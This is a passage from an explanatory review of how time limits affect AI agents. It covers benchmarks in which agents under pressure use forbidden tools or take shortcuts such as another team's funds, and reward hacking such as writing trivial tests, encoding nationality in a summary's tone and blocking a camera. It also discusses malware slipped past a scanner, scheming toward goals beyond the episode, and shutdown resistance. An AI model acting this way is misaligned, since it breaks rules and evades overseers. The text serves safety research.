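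The researchers first let each agent work without a budget limit and recorded the run. They then showed the same model the record up to each step, along with its usage so far, and asked how much more it would need. The answer could be a range or a statement that the task was impossible. Asking afterwards kept the usage for making estimates separate from the usage for the work.

The ranges were often wrong. Gemini did best, on the warehouse task, where 50.2% of its ranges contained the true figure. Models that were better at a task did not always give better estimates. On the search questions, Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% compared with 71.1%), but only 23.1% of its ranges contained the true figure, compared with 36.5% of Sonnet's.

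On all four tasks, all five models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the tokens, and most of their warnings of failure came in the last fifth of the run.

Sonnet 4.5's estimates in Devin were also too low, but had the opposite effect. An agent stops too early if it underestimates its allowance, but carries on too long if it underestimates the remaining work, and may then run out before it can finish gracefully. An accurate countdown corrects only the agent's estimate of its allowance.

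Even these late warnings could save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would save 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

After training on examples, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was about 90% accurate at recognizing which puzzles it could finish, up from 25.5%. Predicting resource use was harder. Even after further training with reinforcement learning, its predicted ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Because the models made these estimates about recorded runs, the results don't show whether an agent would rush or take risks as a real limit approached.

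### Negotiating against the clock

Deadlines in seconds are harder for language models to follow than limits in tokens or turns, because a model has no sense of time passing between messages. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer, including salary, signing bonus and start date. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree. To imitate speech, the software subtracted time for each message at 150 words per minute, and both agents knew this rule.

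Some pairs of agents were told the time limit only once, at the start, while others also saw the seconds remaining at every turn. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest, pairs without the countdown reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%), and pairs with it reached a deal in 97 of 300 (32%). Agents with the countdown were far more likely to accept an offer, although the offers were about equally good in both groups and the conversations about equally long.

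When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a length of time, the same model reached a deal in 98 to 100% of negotiations. With a time limit, a typical message of 93 words took 37 seconds, so even the shortest deadline left time for about six messages. The agents could have agreed within that many turns, but they let the time run out.

In another test, the agents saw the same reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency, without the time left. They made more deals than agents who saw a countdown, who in turn made more than agents who saw the limit only once. Because the reminder never changed, it could not help an agent judge when to compromise. An agent may therefore respond to a deadline because the prompt sounds urgent, without working out how much time remains.

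Further tests in May 2026 looked at whether the agents had merely forgotten the limit or had failed to keep track of time. In the first, the agents saw the original limit again at every turn. In the second, the instructions told them to calculate the elapsed and remaining time before acting. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal, with separate comparison runs for each test:

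| Test | Model | Limit stated once | With the change | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit repeated | GPT-4.1 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| Limit repeated | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| Limit repeated | GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| Agent tracks time | GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| Agent tracks time | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| Agent tracks time | GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

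Repeating the limit helped two of the models a little, so forgetting it explains at most a small part of the problem. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when it tracked the time itself than when it saw the countdown. It evidently could adapt to the deadline, but did so only when told to keep track. The same instruction slightly hurt GPT-5-mini. It hurt much more when Sehgal and colleagues removed the simulated speaking time, with deals falling from 98% to 21% at the shortest deadline.

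The benefit of a countdown also varied between models, and was statistically clear in only five of ten models and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that rushed near the end of its context window, reached almost no deals with or without a countdown, perhaps because it negotiated poorly whatever the time limit. Some models reasoned for so long that they could exchange only a few messages. In a second, harder negotiation, no group exceeded 5%, so there is little basis for comparison.

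Accepting an offer near a deadline is usually sensible and breaks no rules. The experiments show that a visible clock can change an agent's decisions, but they don't show whether it would make the agent careless or dishonest.

### Deadlines and broken rules

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pressure makes agents use forbidden tools. Each agent had a task and two simulated tools, one safe and one dangerous, that could apparently complete it. The instructions warned the agent not to use the dangerous tool and described the harm it would cause. The safe tool always failed with an error message that attributed the failure to the underlying software, so the agent could finish only by using the dangerous one.

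The researchers then sent up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. There were six kinds of pressure, including shortage of time, financial loss, threats to replace the agent and weaker oversight. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which an agent used the forbidden tool at any point:

| Model | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 |
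| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6 | 46.9 |

The rise from 18.6 to 46.9% combines all six kinds of pressure, each of which raised the rate, so it does not measure the effect of a deadline alone. A score for just the time messages would not isolate that effect either, because those messages also changed in other ways. As the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour, they described worse consequences of delay, greater urgency, more resources and closer monitoring, and they came from more senior people, up to executives and board members.

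The agents under pressure also had more opportunities to break the rule. A run without pressure lasted at most 12 turns, while one with every pressure message could last 156, and the safe tool kept failing. Some of the increase may come from these extra turns. The messages probably also had some effect, because in some models more than 90% of the forbidden actions came immediately after a pressure message.

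A later benchmark suggests that the failure of the safe tool may matter more than the wording of the messages. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, and changed one condition at a time. Agents took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, including some in which the rules allowed it.

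Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points, from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Vague rules added 4.8 points, and telling the agent that success was critical added nothing. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular model.

The two benchmarks don't necessarily conflict. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues raised the stakes only in runs where the official procedure still worked, whereas the safe tool in *PropensityBench* never worked. Pressure may have little effect on agents that can finish the task honestly but a large effect on those that can't. Testing this would require runs that combine high stakes with a blocked procedure, which *Instrumental Choices* did not include.

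Some of its tasks contain deadlines. In one, the agent has to submit a computing job in time, and the shortcut is to use a higher-privilege account that it was not assigned. In another, it has to finish an analysis before its machine shuts down for good. But no version of these tasks changes only the deadline, so their results can't show how much the deadline contributed to the agent's behavior.

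A deadline could still lead an agent to break rules if the official procedure takes longer than the time left. If approval takes two hours and the agent has one hour left, the procedure is as useless as if it were blocked. The driver in the Queue of Cars was in a similar position when too little time was left to wait. If this is right, a short deadline should matter much more when approval takes two hours than when it takes two minutes. Neither benchmark tests this prediction.

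A direct test would keep the task, the tools, the consequences and the number of turns the same and change only how much time the agent is told it has left. It should also count skipped checks. Both benchmarks test for forbidden actions, so they would not detect an agent that obeyed every rule but stopped testing its work, which is closer to the behavior Cognition described.

Giving an agent an acceptable way to report failure may reduce rule-breaking, whatever the source of the pressure. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated three tasks with the official procedure blocked, and the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the agents could report through an official channel that they were stuck, they took the shortcut in 4 of 18. A reminder of the policy worked equally well. The samples are small, and most of the remaining shortcuts came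 from a single task in which the agent could solve its problem immediately by taking another team's funds.

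## What time limits imply for harm from short-horizon AI agents

A *short-horizon agent*, whose objective counts only outcomes within a short period, has no reason to avoid damage that appears after that period. For example, it might make a hurried change to a program that passes its tests but corrupts customer records a month later. A supervisor can see other damage before the job is over, such as when an agent takes another team's funds. A short-horizon agent also has little to gain from lasting power, which is why some safety researchers favour short horizons. Which effect matters more depends on how soon the harm arrives and how long power takes to become useful.

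### Why shorter limits leave more harm uncounted

An objective that adds up rewards until step T leaves out any harm that occurs after T. As an agent nears T, more of the harm from its actions falls after the limit. If T is small, the agent is close to the limit for much or all of the episode. Pardo and colleagues warn of riskier actions near the limit, but they don't discuss how the danger changes with episode length.

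Suppose an act earns 1 point at once and costs 10 points 20 steps later. In a 50-step episode, an agent that acts at step 30 pays the cost at step 50, so it loses 9 points overall. If it acts at step 31, the cost falls on step 51, after the episode has ended, so it gains 1 point. In general, a cost that arrives D steps later goes uncounted if the agent acts in the last D of the T steps. With D = 20:

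| Time limit T | Steps at which the act pays | Share of the episode | Such steps per 1,000 steps of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 40% | 400 |
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 1,000 |

The last column assumes that each episode starts as soon as the previous one ends. If the agent could act only once per episode, it would act 1, 20 or 50 times per 1,000 steps, so shorter limits would still lead to more harm.

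Resetting a simulator prevents any harm that the agent's actions would have caused later. In an office or a data centre, that harm still happens, perhaps during a later episode, and the learning algorithm may then attribute it to whatever the agent is doing at that point.

The table assumes that the agent knows the time. Without a clock, the agent must follow the same rule at every step, and it loses an average of 10 × (1 − 20/T) points each time it acts. At T = 50 the loss is 6 points, more than the gain, so the agent never acts. At T = 22 the loss is 0.9 points, less than the gain, so the agent acts at every step. Hiding the clock therefore prevents this harm in a 50-step episode but not in one of 20 or 22 steps.

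The table also leaves out discounting. With γ = 0.99, a 10-point penalty 20 steps away counts as 8.2 points, so the results stay the same. But the same penalty 230 steps away counts as less than 1 point, and the agent ignores it even if the episode has no limit. Discounting can therefore make an agent ignore delayed penalties throughout a task.

Two more assumptions are that nobody penalizes the agent after the episode and that the harmful act is always available. But many harmful acts take preparation, and an agent with 20 steps cannot carry out one that takes 30. Finally, the reward has to reflect harm that occurs before the episode ends. If the reward omits the harm, changing the time limit makes no difference.

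### Why lasting power is worth less to a short-horizon agent

In AI safety, *power* usually means a position from which it is easier to achieve many different goals. Gaining power resembles sharpening the saw in the planks example, because the agent gives up reward now for more reward later. Suppose an agent can take control of extra computers by spending 100 steps without reward, after which it earns 2 points per step instead of 1. Taking control earns more in total than working normally only if more than 200 steps remain. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the agent earns 1,800 points by taking control and 1,000 by working normally. With a limit of 50 or 20 steps, it can't finish taking control.

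The limits that the table shows making the agent careless are therefore the same ones that remove its reason to seek power. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses the removal of that reason as the basis for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a design for a hypothetical AI system at least as capable as a person.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. BoMAI tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. That reward is final before BoMAI can influence anything outside the room, so power over the outside world is useless to it, even if it understands that world perfectly.

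The design needs a further safeguard, because BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise and could form a wrong theory. It might suppose that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, even after the operator leaves. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that changes the number. To discourage such theories, Cohen and colleagues penalize models of the world that use a lot of memory during an episode. They assume that modeling outside events takes more memory than modeling only the room. Under that assumption, they prove that the agent will probably become unambitious eventually if the penalty is severe enough.

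The proof doesn't cover the period before BoMAI has learned enough, and the algorithm requires far too much computation to run. BoMAI is still useful because it shows exactly what would have to be true for a time limit to remove the incentive to seek power. Besides having a time limit, the agent must be unable to affect the outside world in any way that changes its reward before the episode ends.

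An agent that sends emails or edits live software doesn't meet that condition. If it works quickly, it might gain useful power within 50 steps. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that a boxed agent could be built but would be inconvenient for some uses because it couldn't interact frequently with the economy.

Because BoMAI is indifferent to the outside world, it also has no reason to protect that world. Cohen and colleagues consider whether it might blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside, and note that it would have no incentive to disable the threat afterwards. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving.

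BoMAI earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. If it proposes a bridge design and a flaw appears a year later, it has already received its reward. Cohen and colleagues expect operators to discover such faults and become better at judging later proposals, perhaps by asking BoMAI for the best arguments against each proposal. This works if a bad answer does limited damage before anyone notices. BoMAI would have no motive to prefer a harmless answer to an equally convincing disastrous one, or the reverse.

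The case for short horizons has also influenced proposals for regulation. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that the incentive to deceive people and escape their control extends to *long-term planning agents* in general. The Center for AI Policy summarized the article's definition of these agents as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer the plan they expect to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The article proposes barring developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, because tests are unlikely to reveal the danger.

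Such a rule wouldn't cover short-horizon agents. That is reasonable if its purpose is to prevent agents from escaping control, but the rule wouldn't address harm from short-horizon agents that are careless about later damage. Regulators would also have to measure the horizon in calendar time, since 50 steps might take a second or a year.

### Foresight supplied by an overseer

Somebody else can do the looking ahead for a short-horizon agent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted training with rewards from a far-sighted overseer. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent maximizes

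r = immediate reward + approval

for each step separately, as if γ were 0. The approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves future prospects. In the example with a gain of 1 and a later cost of 10, an overseer who expects the cost can subtract 10 points immediately. The act is then worth −9 at every step, whatever the time limit. An agent trained in this way can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose individual steps the overseer approves of.

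An agent trained with MONA always looks one step ahead, so its incentives don't change as a time limit approaches. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward for something its designers don't want. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods.

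In a programming task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests even if they were too simple. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests, which earned high reward but led to bad programs. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In a loan task, the same model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then had to accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its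 decisions changed too. The MONA-trained model didn't do this, and it scored about as high as possible without using nationality.

The last setting is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent with a long enough horizon blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole for a double reward. The one-step agent does the task as intended if the approval is accurate. When the approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but an even longer horizon led it to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, at some intermediate horizon the agent did well without blocking the camera.

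These results support the claim that shorter horizons can remove an incentive to prepare a later cheat. They come from deliberately simple settings, and the two with language models had only two steps per episode. Cheats that need only one step remain possible, such as the programming model writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it may prevent agents from learning good strategies that people don't understand. They expect that drawback to become worth accepting as systems grow more capable.

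*MONA* also describes agents with an intermediate horizon, which count the rewards of the next M steps and then use the overseer's approval. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a model that learns to optimize for a single action may be less likely to take over than one that learns to optimize for a whole episode, but just as useful in typical cases.

### Fixes that pull in different directions

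The standard fixes for time limits were meant to improve learning, and they affect the two kinds of harm differently. Showing the agent the time remaining lets it learn accurate values for a time-limited task. It also lets the agent identify exactly when a delayed penalty will fall outside the episode, as in the Last Moment problem.

Hiding the clock can prevent that, but it distorts the agent's value estimates and may make gaining power look more attractive. Suppose the limit is 180 steps and the agent can take control of extra computers as before. Taking control would earn 80 × 2 = 160 points, compared with 180 for normal work. Without a clock, one-step bootstrapping treats timeouts as random. If they are equally common in every state, the agent values normal work at 180 points but taking control at about 206. Like the agent in the Two-Goal Gridworld, it overvalues a reward that it has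 too little time to collect.

Partial-episode bootstrapping (PEB) can make an agent account for penalties that arrive after a timeout, provided that the agent's input shows that a penalty is on its way and the agent has seen in training what follows. If each penalty arrives 20 steps after the act that causes it, an agent trained in 50-step episodes sees the results of acts from the first 30 steps and can apply what it learns to later acts. In 20-step episodes, every penalty would arrive after the timeout, so PEB has no data on the penalties unless some episodes start with one already on its way.

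PEB also makes the agent count rewards after the timeout, including those from taking control. With γ = 0.99, normal work is worth 100 points and taking control about 73, because the doubled reward starts only after 100 steps of preparation and is discounted for that delay. With γ = 0.999, normal work is worth 1,000 points and taking control about 1,810. The training episodes could be as short as before, since PEB can join experience from many short episodes into one long plan.

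This may also affect how an agent responds to shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley discusses two theorems implying that, under seemingly innocuous conditions, agents will rarely lack a preference about when they are shut down. If an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long one, any improvement to the long run makes the agent prefer it, and the agent might then resist being stopped. An objective that counts reward beyond the training limit can make long runs better.

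Random endings do better in this example. If the episode has a 2% chance of stopping after each step, it lasts 50 steps on average. The 10-point cost then counts as 10 × 0.98²⁰, or 6.7 points, at every step, so the agent never acts. Taking control is worth about 13 points, compared with 50 for normal work. The table compares the treatments:

| Treatment | Act with a delayed cost | Taking control |
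|---|---|---|
| Visible clock, T = 50 | Pays in the last 20 steps | Never pays |
| Hidden clock, T = 50 | Doesn't pay | Never pays |
| PEB | Doesn't pay if the agent has learned about the cost | Pays if γ is above about 0.993 |
| Random ending, 2% per step | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

A random ending that averages 20 steps still leaves an expected cost of 3.6 points, whereas a fixed 20-step limit removes the cost completely. But random endings work here only because the harm arrives much sooner than the benefits of power. If the cost came after 200 steps, it would count as less than 0.2 points at a 2% stopping chance, and the agent would act at every step. A lower stopping chance would make the cost count more but also make power more valuable. For harms that take years to appear, there may be no episode length that deters them without also rewarding power.

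### Penalties during the episode and reviews afterwards

As in the Last Moment problem, a penalty applied as soon as the agent acts works only if someone knows what the consequences will be. If the overseer doesn't notice a hurried edit, or thinks it is harmless, the agent receives no penalty.

An automatic monitor can apply penalties more often, but agents may learn to avoid detection. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending malicious software. If it is penalized whenever a scanner detects the software, an ordinary agent might learn to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

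Their loan experiment shows that a model can learn to pass information in a disguised form, but it is weak evidence that the penalty caused the disguise. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and the model learned to hide it. However, they once reversed the penalty by accident, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the model still hid it, probably because it already tended to avoid the subject.

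Trainers could also delay the reward. In the 20-step example, they could wait another 20 steps after the agent stops, then subtract any penalties that have arisen by then. The act would no longer raise the agent's total reward, whichever step the agent took it on. The agent would still act for only 20 steps, but its training would make it sensitive to results over all 40.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) has terms for this difference. The *intuitive episode* is a natural unit of activity, such as one game or one job. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. If training rewards a one-hour job based on a review a month later, the incentivized episode lasts about a month. The job's time limit therefore doesn't show how far ahead the agent has reason to look.

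A delayed review also gives the agent a reason to influence it. During that month, the agent would gain from anything that hid damage or gave it control over the scores. BoMAI avoids this because the operator gives the reward before leaving the room, but the reward therefore can't reflect what happens when someone uses the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this problem in the loan task by replacing the overseer's forecast with the result obtained when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. Using this outcome brought back the cheating that MONA had prevented. The agent soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary so that the copy would use it.

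They therefore recommend basing approval on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on its real results. This protects against strategies the overseer doesn't understand, but it leaves the agent indifferent to harm the overseer doesn't foresee. Reviewing real outcomes can catch unforeseen harm, but it gives less protection against strategies the overseer doesn't understand. It suits harm that arrives soon and is hard to hide, such as a server crash. Neither method is reliable alone for slow harm that an agent could disguise.

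### Goals that extend beyond the episode

The argument so far assumes that the agent pursues the return it was trained on. That is true by definition of an ideal maximizer such as BoMAI, and the Hopper's dive shows that a trained network can come close. A language model learns from human writing as well as from rewards, so it may have other goals. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive from training but doesn't guarantee what the model will do. If developers have given the model a particular character, it could cheat because of that character in ways the training doesn't encourage.

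Carlsmith describes two ways a model could acquire goals that extend beyond the episode. In the first, the model might acquire such a goal without taking its training into account. For example, a goal of writing reliable software could earn the same rewards in training as a goal of writing software that seems reliable until the episode ends. A model with the goal of writing reliable software would avoid delayed harm even when that harm didn't affect its reward, so a goal that extends beyond the episode could be beneficial.

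The other source depends on the model understanding its training. Many long-term goals would give such a model a reason to perform well, because good performance could help it gain power later. Training would then reinforce both the performance and the goal behind it. Carlsmith calls performing well for this reason *scheming*. If it occurred, a short episode would not provide the safety that Cohen and colleagues want, because the model would be using the episode to pursue a goal beyond it.

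One reply is that training can weaken these goals. When several copies of a model work on the same program and each earns reward for its own part, a copy that sacrifices its reward to help a later episode scores lower. Carlsmith also considers *adversarial training*, in which developers look for situations that bring out unwanted behaviour and train against it. They could tempt a model to give up reward during the episode for something after it ends, and penalize it for doing so. But a model that recognized the test could pass it and keep its goal. If episodes never affect one another, ordinary training offers few opportunities to penalize long-term goals.

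A model that pursues reward can have a short or a long horizon. OpenAI defines *reward-seeking* as behaviour in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect another aim, such as gaining influence later. If it values only the current episode's reward, the argument about delayed harm applies directly. If it seeks later influence, it has a reason to avoid harm that would lead developers to retrain it, even if that harm would occur after the time limit.

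Good behaviour near the end of an episode is hard to interpret. A model might refrain from a harmful act because it cares about the damage, because it is protecting goals that extend beyond the episode, or because it doesn't realize the episode is about to end.

### Agents that run for longer than they did in training

A deployed agent often can't tell when its episode will end, or what counts as the end. For example, a coding job may continue after the agent writes a summary, and a user may return with another request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misjudged how much of its context window remained, and some negotiating agents let a deadline pass even though they knew the time limit. Errors like these could make an agent careless before its episode is close to ending, or prevent it from exploiting the end when it comes.

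A habit that didn't lower an agent's score in training can also lower it greatly when the agent runs for longer. Suppose an agent trains in 20-step episodes and learns to take the act with the delayed penalty at every step. If it then runs for 1,000 steps without a reset, it gains 1,000 points from its acts, but the penalties for the first 980 now arrive during the run and total 9,800 points. An agent that was still learning might correct this after the first penalties arrived, but one whose training had finished would continue.

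Longer use could equally weaken the safety case for short horizons. If an agent leaves notes for its successors, together they could carry out a plan that takes longer than any single episode. An agent that strictly maximizes the current episode's reward would have no reason to start such a plan, but one with longer-term goals might.

The deadline tests on language models don't settle how far the argument applies to them, because none varied how long the harm took to arrive. A test that changed only the deadline could include a tempting act whose penalty always arrived 20 steps later. An agent that maximized its return and knew how many steps remained would take that act only in the last 20 steps. If the agent took it equally often throughout the episode, something other than the time limit would be the more likely cause. Researchers would also need to let some runs continue past the stated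 limit to find out whether the agent had left damage behind.
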